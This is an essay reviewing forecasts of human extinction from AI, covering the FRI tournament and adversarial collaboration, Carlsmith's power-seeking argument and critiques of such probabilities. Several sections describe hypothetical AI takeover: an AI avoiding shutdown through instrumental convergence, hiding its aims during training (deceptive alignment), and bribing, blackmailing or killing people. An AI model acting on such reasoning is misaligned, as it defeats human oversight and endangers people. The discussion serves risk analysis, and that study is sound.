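
FRI suggests that the skeptics may have been thinking of the difficulty of reaching people in remote places, the possibility that an AI would kill many people for some other purpose and then stop, and an effective response from the survivors. The skeptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". Another, whom FRI calls Blake, put the other team's name in scare quotes because Blake was also concerned about the risk.

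### Whether each side could explain the other

To check that participants understood the views they rejected, FRI asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments from each side. The researchers then compared the arguments each group chose for its own side with those its opponents chose for that side.

The skeptics made six kinds of argument. The concerned group reproduced four of them: that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring a dangerous technology under control. It paid less attention to the claims that nobody has good evidence that AI systems would want to harm people on a large scale, and that 2100 is too soon for extinction. A concerned participant called Quentin did take up the timing argument, saying the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point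 was the time it would take to build AI into the economy.

The skeptics did slightly better. The concerned group's case also had six headings, and the skeptics matched five: the speed of recent progress, the poor fit of historical base rates, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), the pressure on developers to hurry, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. They missed the argument that survival would need many things to go right, which is the reverse of their own favourite argument. Blake wrote in the character of a worried participant complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

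FRI asked for the best arguments and let people name only three, so leaving one out doesn't prove that someone failed to understand it. The matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because FRI's own researchers grouped the answers and judged how similar they were. A harder test would give outside judges unlabelled summaries and ask them which ones believers wrote.

FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group in general, but not whether they felt it had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or worse. A few participants added that their opponents had misunderstood them or got facts wrong.

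### How far this answers the complaint

It is now hard to claim that the superforecasters, or at least these nine, simply hadn't heard the case for high risk. They had already spent months in the tournament, and they then spent two full working weeks on AI alone, with a reading list, tutors and opponents that people sympathetic to the case had helped choose. McCluskey's worry about weak experts is also somewhat less convincing, since it would be odd if Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended poor advocates. However, he had asked for more machine-learning expertise, and the concerned group included generalists as well as AI safety researchers.

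The 2023 study's most obvious weakness is its choice of skeptics. They had heard the arguments in 2022 and still put the risk below 1%, so they may have been harder to persuade than most superforecasters. FRI did not choose the 2022 superforecasters for their doubts about AI, and their estimates fell slightly, but they had much less time for the subject. Each study partly makes up for the other's main weakness. Neither exposed undecided superforecasters to 80 hours of good argument, which would be the best test of Alexander's complaint.

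The opposite complaint, that the experts live in a bubble, got a weaker test. The concerned participants worked less than half as long as the skeptics, and the extra reading and sessions with specialists were meant to teach the skeptics the case for worry. FRI arranged nothing comparable to teach the concerned participants how the skeptics think. Because recruitment went through the funder and the wider effective altruism community, many of the concerned participants also probably knew the same people and had read the same things. So if more exposure could still move anyone, it may be the concerned participants, whose changes in estimate all went in the same direction.

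Isch and colleagues surveyed scholars about other adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. If any shift counts, the 2023 study was not unusual, since half of its participants moved at least slightly toward the other side. Scientists in these projects can usually run an experiment together, but FRI's participants had only one another's reasoning and news reports to go on, and most of the questions they devised will have no answer until 2030.

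The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) finds "moderate evidence" against the complaint in the body of its report and "strong evidence" in the conclusion. With 22 participants, "moderate" seems right. FRI also asks whether a smaller group that worked well together and had research assistants, more time and in-person meetings would have done better.

Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a kind of understanding deeper than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. A mechanic can repeat a colleague's claim that a seal has failed because a test came out positive, without knowing how often the test is wrong. Similarly, a skeptic can state the argument from instrumental convergence as well as any AI safety researcher and give it a tenth of the weight. Eight weeks were enough for most participants to learn the other side's arguments, but they still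 disagreed about how much those arguments should count.

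## How each side reached its number

Participants in the 2023 study argued in writing for eight weeks, and Rosenberg and colleagues reprint many of the exchanges under invented first names. The skeptics' names run alphabetically from Ash to Kim, and the concerned participants' from Pascal to Zoe. Teams in the 2022 tournament also summarized their discussions in writing, and Hadshar condensed these summaries into lists of arguments for and against. Few of these arguments need technical knowledge, and participants sometimes made the best point for the other side.

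### The case for a very low number

Flint, a skeptic, listed what extinction would require. AI would have to surpass people by a wide margin, gain a large physical presence and escape human control completely. It would then have to be either so mindless that it used up nearly everything on Earth or so determined that it hunted down people in every sort of terrain. Flint thought that each step was possible but that extinction would require close to the worst outcome at every one. Three skeptics named this as their biggest disagreement with the other group.

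Wesley replied that the case for danger is short. People are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. On that view, some items on Flint's list are unnecessary. For example, Quentin thought an AI wouldn't need robots because it could bribe or blackmail people, or work entirely through computer systems.

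Even a hostile and very capable AI would have trouble reaching everybody. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, the capital of Canada's Nunavut territory, a city of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike pointed out that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live off the land, so if they alone survived, more than seven million people would be left. Ike thought an all-out nuclear war was very likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%, and expected much the same of an engineered virus. Kim added that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, and that a weaker one that did need to would probably fail.

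Pascal, from the concerned group, answered that anything able to kill 60% of humanity would be smart enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone. Pascal said it might spend years winning public favor and building a world in which few people lived out of reach. When Pascal asked whether it would matter if an AI could cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources, Flint agreed that it would. Claire, who had drawn a comparison with people's treatment of ants, thought that people might get rid of ants too if doing so took so few resources.

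If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times as large. Pascal doubted that causing extinction would be so cheap even then, unless AI had also invented some radically new technology. At 30% a year the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that extinction would be that cheap. Pascal broadly accepted the skeptics' account of how hard the task is, so the remaining dispute was over how much power AI would eventually control. Few other exchanges in the study turned conflicting intuitions into a quantity that both sides could discuss.

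Skeptics also distrusted the kind of reasoning behind the fear. Gus had followed the theoretical arguments about AI's goals and believed such thought experiments deserved a lot of suspicion. Blake found the individual points reasonable but said that theories usually fail in practice unless they are firmly grounded in something like mathematics. Blake's example of a scare that came to little was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, though programmers had spent years fixing the fault before then. Stella, on the concerned side, stated the same objection better, saying that the case for danger relies on long lines of reasoning, few direct observations and vague concepts such as intelligence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong.

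Wesley replied with the kind of thought experiment that Gus disliked. Wesley asked Blake to imagine that an alien species arrived on Earth, far more intelligent than people and wanting quite different things. It might, for example, breathe carbon dioxide and find oxygen poisonous. Would Blake still base a forecast on the fact that humanity has survived so far? If not, Wesley said, they really disagreed about whether AI would resemble the aliens, and they should discuss that. Blake agreed. So at least one skeptic did not reject theory altogether, and several said they would raise their estimates if a real system showed the dangerous behavior that the theory predicts.

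Another argument for a low number is that most goals an AI might have don't require anyone's death. Gus thought a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, could have any attitude from benevolence to hatred, and might be happy to spend its time on pure mathematics. Gus put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15% and suspected some other skeptics would find this high. Blake observed that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on the planet. Ash and Dean argued that violence and deception use up resources and invite retaliation. Some tournament teams suggested that an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

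Concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without hating them, because people occupy land and use energy that it could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off. Xander didn't think resources in space would save humanity, because an AI would be shortest of resources at the start of its expansion, when it had only Earth's. Riley argued that an AI with goals bad enough to make it kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about the other 40% either.

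This disagreement about goals accounts for a lot of the gap. In a survey during the project, the median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics, a ratio of about 800 before rounding. The groups were much closer on the probability that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction, with medians of 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 18.

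Skeptics also expected society to respond. Kim wrote that governments had begun to pay attention after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that everyone would care more as AI became more powerful. James compared the likely safeguards to an immune system, in which some AIs would search for others that had gone wrong. James also described a "warning paradox," in which a low estimate can be right partly because other people's high estimates make everyone careful. Some tournament teams doubted that people would put AI in charge of critical systems, because the risk would be obvious.

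Riley thought the record of global regulation was much worse than this. Nuclear weapons had spread despite efforts to stop them, countries had come close to nuclear war several times, and the response to climate change had been poor. Riley added that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Other tournament teams expected people to hand critical systems to AI because AI would run them much more efficiently. The nuclear example can support either side, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

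Finally, skeptics thought technology spreads slowly. Ash, who knew how hard it is to keep machines running, said that for humanlike robots to be common by 2030, a consumer market should already have existed in 2023. Dean pointed out that an AI might design better chips but would still have to wait for people to build the factories.

Xander argued that AI could speed up research long before it had robots. In 2023 GPT-4 cost about six cents for 600 to 700 words, and Xander had used it to write long programs for a dollar or two, far less than a human researcher would charge for a similar amount of work. Kim answered that Google could already afford to hire more AI researchers and had chosen not to, presumably because it didn't expect them to be worth the cost. Dean was 90% confident that OpenAI could not run millions of copies of GPT-4 at once. Delay alone would only postpone the danger, and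 several skeptics did expect more of it after 2100.

### The case for a high number

Teshi, a member of the concerned group, said that skeptics list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like Teshi list what has to go right for it to survive. Wesley, another member, compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. The driver has managed to steer so far, and an observer who forecasts from the past will predict that this continues. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the crash would happen but thought the driver would die unless somebody fixed the engine.

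Blake accepted the analogy up to a point and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash. But anyone who gives a high estimate for extinction by 2100 is also predicting when the crash will come, which Blake compared to predicting that the car will crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. Blake suspected that people think their own lifetimes are special. This is a fair objection to picking a date at random, but it is weaker if there is a particular reason to expect very capable AI this century, and both groups thought there was. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

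The concerned group's favorite precedent was the arrival of a more intelligent species. After humans reached most continents, many large mammals there died out, and several other human species disappeared after *Homo sapiens* emerged. Teshi expected advanced AI to determine the planet's future, much as humans, rather than other mammals, now shape most of its surface.

Ike replied that people have not set out to destroy any species because it was a threat, and saw no reason for a rapidly growing AI to spend energy on killing every human. But Ike granted that humans have driven many species extinct without intending to. This supports the concerned side, whose members mostly worry that AI would be indifferent to humans. The precedent may still be less grim than they had assumed, since evidence about other human species led one concerned participant to lower their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%.

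Concerned participants also thought that the usual forecasting method of starting from how often similar things have happened was of little use here. Pascal said that base rates are not very helpful if AI can make the world economy grow by 15% a year, because nothing like that has happened before. Wesley noted that different reference classes suggest different starting points, which should at least make people wary of extremely confident ones. Participants' examples included the Industrial Revolution, the economic growth that followed other new technologies, and Y2K, which suggest a probability near zero, as well as the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, which suggest a high one.

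Skeptics agreed that no reference class was perfect, but they thought it safer to rely on history, in which big changes have usually taken longer than people predicted, than on an argument from first principles. Some tournament teams added that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Other teams drew the opposite lesson from recent years, when AI had improved faster than people predicted.

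### Instrumental convergence

The most technical argument for a high estimate is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The standard example is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. It works out that people might turn it off and that their bodies and cities contain useful material, so it kills everyone to keep running and use the material for paper clips.

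Eve, a skeptic, posted Andrei Plakhov's reply to this story. Plakhov, who leads AI work at the Russian technology company Yandex, argued that the story assumes an unlimited goal, and that engineers don't train systems that way. They use regularization, which means techniques that reward small, simple solutions and penalize extreme ones. A realistic factory AI, he said, would aim to make a good number of paper clips in a short time on a fixed budget, and the reward for additional clips would level off. Such a system might steal, evade taxes or ignore safety rules, and people might die as a result, but it would gain nothing by converting the Earth into paper clips.

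Wesley replied that few researchers worried about AI risk still rely on the paper-clip story, and that limited goals don't remove the problem. Wesley cited a mathematical paper co-written by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, which found a tendency to seek power in a wide class of decision-makers, including ones that settle for a good enough result.

Suppose an AI can end up in ten situations. People have shut it down in one of them, and it is still running in the other nine. If its goal ranks the ten situations at random, there is a nine in ten chance that its favorite is one where it is still running. It then has a reason to avoid shutdown, even though shutdown is not part of its goal. Now suppose the AI has no favorite, but picks at random from all the situations that are good enough. It will still end up running nine times out of ten, because shutdown is only one of the ten situations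 and is no more likely than the others to be good enough.

A skeptic can dispute the example's assumption that goals are random, because developers choose how to train their systems. Dean thought that general intelligence would probably come from models trained on human data, which would pick up human goals and values. Stella doubted this, because a system can imitate people without sharing their motives, just as a person can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal. Such a system might behave very differently in a situation unlike its training.

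A skeptic can also accept the result and deny that it leads to extinction, because avoiding shutdown falls far short of killing eight billion people. Eve thought the misbehavior seen in real systems consisted of shortcuts that made them worse at their jobs, and Dean mentioned game-playing programs that learned to stand still because this was the easiest way to avoid losing points. Wesley thought that ordinary cheating and taking control of the world involve the same sort of reasoning, and that the difference is how powerful the system is. Neither side could test this in 2023, and the exchange became heated enough that Eve apologized.

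Stella argued that even if most developers build systems with modest goals, somebody will eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited one. Systems that are safe because of limits on what they can do may be unable to stop it. On this view, a low rate of dangerous goals is not very reassuring, because one dangerous system may be enough to cause extinction. Kim replied skeptically that AI systems that wanted to preserve themselves would try to prevent anyone from building a deadly rival.

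### Unsolved alignment and competition

Concerned participants took the slow progress on alignment as evidence that the problem is hard. Stella noted that many very competent people had worked on it with limited results. Riley argued that developers have a narrow target to hit, because an AI will very probably not regard our existence as the best use of the world unless they direct it toward preserving human civilization and its independence.

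Wesley thought the two most important problems were scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training while hiding different aims. Wesley thought humanity would be fine if people solved both, and would have about an even chance of surviving if they didn't. This view is less gloomy than the car analogy suggests, since it allows a good chance of surviving by luck.

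Eve thought that alignment and training were the same process. Companies already trained language models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers could inspect the answers that the training process rated highly, notice when it was rewarding the wrong thing, and correct it. Each correction would also strengthen the model's humanlike outlook. Eve considered it fantastical that a language model could hide its aims until deployment unless it could control its own training. James thought that the worried side underrated very good but imperfect safeguards. Some tournament teams thought AI might help with safety research, while others expected safety to fall behind because developers would have only a few chances to get it right.

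Competition could make all of this worse. Riley argued that a company keeps the profit from a successful AI system, while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. The company may therefore accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth. In a hypothetical case where ten companies each take an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Zoe added that countries would find it harder to cooperate once they saw advanced AI as a strategic advantage.

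Some skeptics thought that rivalry could protect people. One had worried about a military AI race but came to think that separate national systems might contain a misaligned AI that tried to seize power. Stella, on the concerned side, conceded that if AI improves smoothly, there may be many systems of nearly equal ability, and they may prefer keeping existing institutions to letting one of them take over. The argument is weaker if one system pulls far ahead. Teshi expected something like that, reasoning that human-level AI would soon produce AI much better than human experts.

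### Five steps and three safeguards

Teshi's contrast between the two ways of reasoning is easy to put into numbers. All the numbers here are invented. A skeptic thinks that extinction requires five things to happen and gives each a 30% chance:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

A concerned forecaster thinks that survival requires three safeguards to work and gives each a 90% chance:

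0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction

Neither person sounds extreme, since the skeptic thinks every step toward disaster could easily happen and the concerned forecaster is confident in every safeguard. Yet their odds of extinction differ by a factor of about 150, not far from the factor of 208 between the two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 study.

Adding detail moves the two estimates further apart. A sixth step at 30% lowers the skeptic's estimate to 0.07%, and a fourth safeguard at 90% raises the other forecaster's to 34%. A forecaster who thinks of more conditions will therefore become surer of their original answer, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

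In both calculations, each probability must be estimated as if the earlier conditions have already been met. An AI that has escaped human control is probably better than average at defeating attempts to stop it, so if the first step happens, the rest become more likely. If the skeptic gives the first step 30% and each later one 60%, the result is 3.9%, or 16 times the original estimate. On the other side, a world in which the first safeguard works is probably a careful and competent one, so the later safeguards are more likely to work too. If the two later safeguards each have a 97% chance of working, the risk falls from 27% to 15%. After both corrections, the two sides' odds differ by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 150.

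The list a person writes affects their answer because nobody can list every possible future, and any they leave out are counted toward the default outcome. That default is survival for the skeptic and extinction for the concerned forecaster. A perfectly consistent person would reach the same answer from either list, since extinction either happens or it doesn't.

On a call with Wesley, Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how Blake got from there to a chance of roughly one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for a million possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley then asked why people would be fine in 99% of those unknown futures, since most random arrangements of the world's atoms contain no humans.

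Wesley's question is a good one, but random arrangements of atoms are a poor guide to the future, which will grow out of a world with eight billion people who want to stay alive. Humanity's long record of survival supports Blake's default, though in that time people never shared the planet with something more intelligent than themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues describe both groups as agreeing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The groups disagree about which claim is more extraordinary, that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will go on living alongside something smarter than itself.

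### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six premises

In one exercise, superforecasters estimated the probability of each step in a single argument. The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their own position well enough to see how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. According to the summary *power seeking ai and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% a year later.

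Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022 and later discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. The table gives Carlsmith's original probabilities and the superforecasters' final medians.

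| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
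| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six, estimated directly | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, giving them a combined probability of 42% compared with his 21%. They accepted that powerful AI was coming, that companies would want it, and that alignment would be hard.

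The two sides are fairly close on the chance of a very costly accident. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 10% using the superforecasters' numbers and 14% using Carlsmith's. A trillion dollars was about 1% of world output in 2021, so this would be a serious disaster, but the world could recover from it.

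Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about what happens next. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control, and the superforecasters gave 5%. Changing only that 5% to 40% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 1.7%. Their number is low mainly because they believed people would notice a disaster and stop it. One reviewer of the report compared a misaligned AI to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. China probably seeks power, but competition with other countries keeps it in check, and the reviewer expected the same of a misaligned AI.

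The final premise, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on what a good future is, since a person could think that humanity might live well under AI rule. The superforecasters' 40% therefore lowers their total for reasons that have little to do with predicting events. Without that premise, their product would be 0.5% and Carlsmith's 5.4%, which still leaves a tenfold gap.

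In the bottom rows, the superforecasters' estimates for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%. Multiplying medians is only a rough check, but some individuals were much less consistent. One gave an overall probability of 15% after assigning the premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. Critics of long chains of premises call this sort of problem the multi-stage fallacy, in which people forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or avoid probabilities near 100%, so the product comes out too low.

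People may also inflate their direct estimates. In the 2023 study, one skeptic who had estimated 0.2% worked through a series of questions based on Carlsmith's and got about 0.002%, a hundredth of that. They said they had been hedging upward, partly because 2100 was so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. They then cut their estimate, but only to 0.1%.

Good Judgment also asked for the chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. The median was 6%, well above the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, though this question assumes that the technology arrives and allows 130 more years for something to go wrong.

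Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat after the exercise, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much. He thought successful forecasters' main advantage might be deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to put into an argument.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, reviewed the same report and put the risk above 77%. Like Teshi, he objected to the structure of the argument because he thought survival, not catastrophe, needs many things to go right. He also disagreed with the superforecasters about accidents. He thought an AI could do enormous damage and still leave people able to correct the mistake only if its ability fell within a narrow range, and he did not trust governments and companies to respond well even to such a warning.

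## The view that the numbers say little

The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report gave its argument about a 1% chance of being right, while Soares gave it more than 77%. A third camp thinks such a spread is to be expected because nobody can estimate the probability. If so, the gap between superforecasters and AI experts is unsurprising, since both groups were guessing.

The fullest case for this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They argue that nobody would act on that number without asking for the evidence, and that governments should treat forecasts of AI extinction the same way. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they oppose using them to justify burdensome restrictions,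 such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept.

### Past cases, theory and judgment

Most estimates of risk rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20%. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit does. In their view, none of the precedents forecasters have proposed shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

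A probability can also follow from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's farming. This may be why the tournament's two groups agreed on the risk from non-human causes, at about 0.004%. There is no comparable theory for the risk from AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky, and the arrival date has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

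Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100. The odds at the ends of that range differ by a factor of 54, whereas the two groups' median odds differed by a factor of 8. A quarter of the AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

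On this account, the debates didn't produce agreement because nobody had evidence to contribute. A clever story about a hostile AI is about as easy to invent whether or not AI will be dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people mostly kept the beliefs they arrived with.

Random guessing would not explain why superforecasters gave low estimates and AI experts high ones before either group had seen the other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap to selection. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high estimate can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. All of these would push estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates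 might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the number. That rule about the burden of proof is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record is a poor reason to trust an unexplained estimate of a rare event's probability. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and G's accuracy score is only slightly worse on those.

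G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F's average advantage per question is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, the number needed to tell F from G grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or about a hundred million questions, and as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or about a trillion.

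These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so one can get a luckier set. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions for the logarithmic score, still far more than the hundreds in a superforecaster's record. So a superforecaster who always overstates tiny risks could have the same record as one who judges them correctly. Underestimates are easier to expose, because an event that someone called impossible needs to happen only once to show the error. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range.

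Forecasting also gets harder over longer periods. In Tetlock's 25-year study, experts still beat a simple extrapolation from past rates on some kinds of question, but their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. Nobody has tested forecasts more than 25 years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues say of the task they set their participants that there is "no evidence that anyone can do this well".

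P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Harford also describes a new project that may help, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is involved. AI systems in the project forecast harms from AI that range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They give the largest harm less than a 0.5% chance by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Researchers will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may show how accurate the forecasts of larger ones are. That would require the same forecasting skill to apply to both, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

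### How much the answers depend on the question

Some participants in the 2023 study also had doubts about the forecasts. Stella, on the concerned side, called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". Gus, a skeptic, thought long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable. When FRI asked about the future price of computing power, Blake admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise".

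The time people spent on a question could also change their answers. FRI asked participants how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI had caused two separate events that killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said 37%. When FRI asked again and recommended an hour, the median was 17%. The estimate if no such events happened was about 23% both times, so the deaths raised the estimated risk in the first round but lowered it in the second. Over the same two rounds, the skeptics' median rose from 0.32% to 1.30%.

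Extra time may not be the only cause, because FRI also made the wording more rigorous before the second round. The concerned participants still disagreed after an hour, with one putting the risk after such events at 6% and another at 90%. FRI discarded 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

A change of format had a far larger effect on the public. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had put the tournament's main questions to several hundred people online. Their median was 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with their known probabilities and let them answer in the form "1 in N". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which was 600,000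 times lower than before.

The lower answers are hard to believe as well. One in 15 million is about 600 times smaller than the 0.004% chance that the tournament's groups gave to extinction from non-human causes alone. When FRI repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on offer. They may only have meant that extinction was very unlikely. The new format also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it's unclear which mattered more.

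Rethink Priorities (2024) describes another survey of the American public, in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The public's estimate is therefore 15%, 2% or almost nothing, depending on the survey.

Examples can also improve a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

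When Karger gave that interview in 2024, FRI had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities than most people and gave sensible answers about asteroids, so the format would probably affect them much less. But even a tenfold change would exceed the eightfold gap between their medians. If the format lowered both groups' odds by the same factor, the gap would stay the same, but the level of both estimates would be in doubt.

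### Pooling 0.12% and 20%

Amanda Shendruk (2026), who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, calls an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She argues that combining experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one.

Even a person who trusted the individual numbers would have trouble combining them. The 2023 study ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The plain average is 10.06%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of one person's odds times the other's:

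√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

The median of all 22 individual forecasts is 2.2%, midway between the highest forecast among the 11 skeptics (2%) and the lowest among the 11 concerned participants (2.4%).

| Method | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two medians' odds | 1.7% |
| Median of all 22 people | 2.2% |
| Average of the two medians | 10.1% |
| Average of all 22 people | 12.1% |

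The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds fits better with Bayes's rule, because if new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by three, it also multiplies the pooled odds by three. But one very low forecast can pull it close to zero. The lowest estimate at the start of the study was 0.0000001%. Pooled with the concerned group's initial median of 25%, it gives about 0.002% by the geometric mean and 12.5% by the plain average.

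The method of averaging hardly matters when people's forecasts are close. To estimate how likely a warning sign was, Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's 15% with the 31.5% given by Yael, a concerned participant. The geometric mean they used was 22%, while a plain average would have been 23%. The method makes a big difference only when people strongly disagree, and then a single figure also hides the disagreement. Someone who saw only 10% or 1.7% would not know that half of the participants gave 2% or less and that the highest forecast was 55%.

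A single undecided person has the same problem. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 10%, even though they don't believe the risk is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as another reason it's hard to know what a reported number means.

### What the numbers are good for

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, the host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian probability only has to express how strongly a person believes something, and people can have beliefs about events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They say they object to weak evidence, not to giving a unique event a probability, so the criticism misses most of their case.

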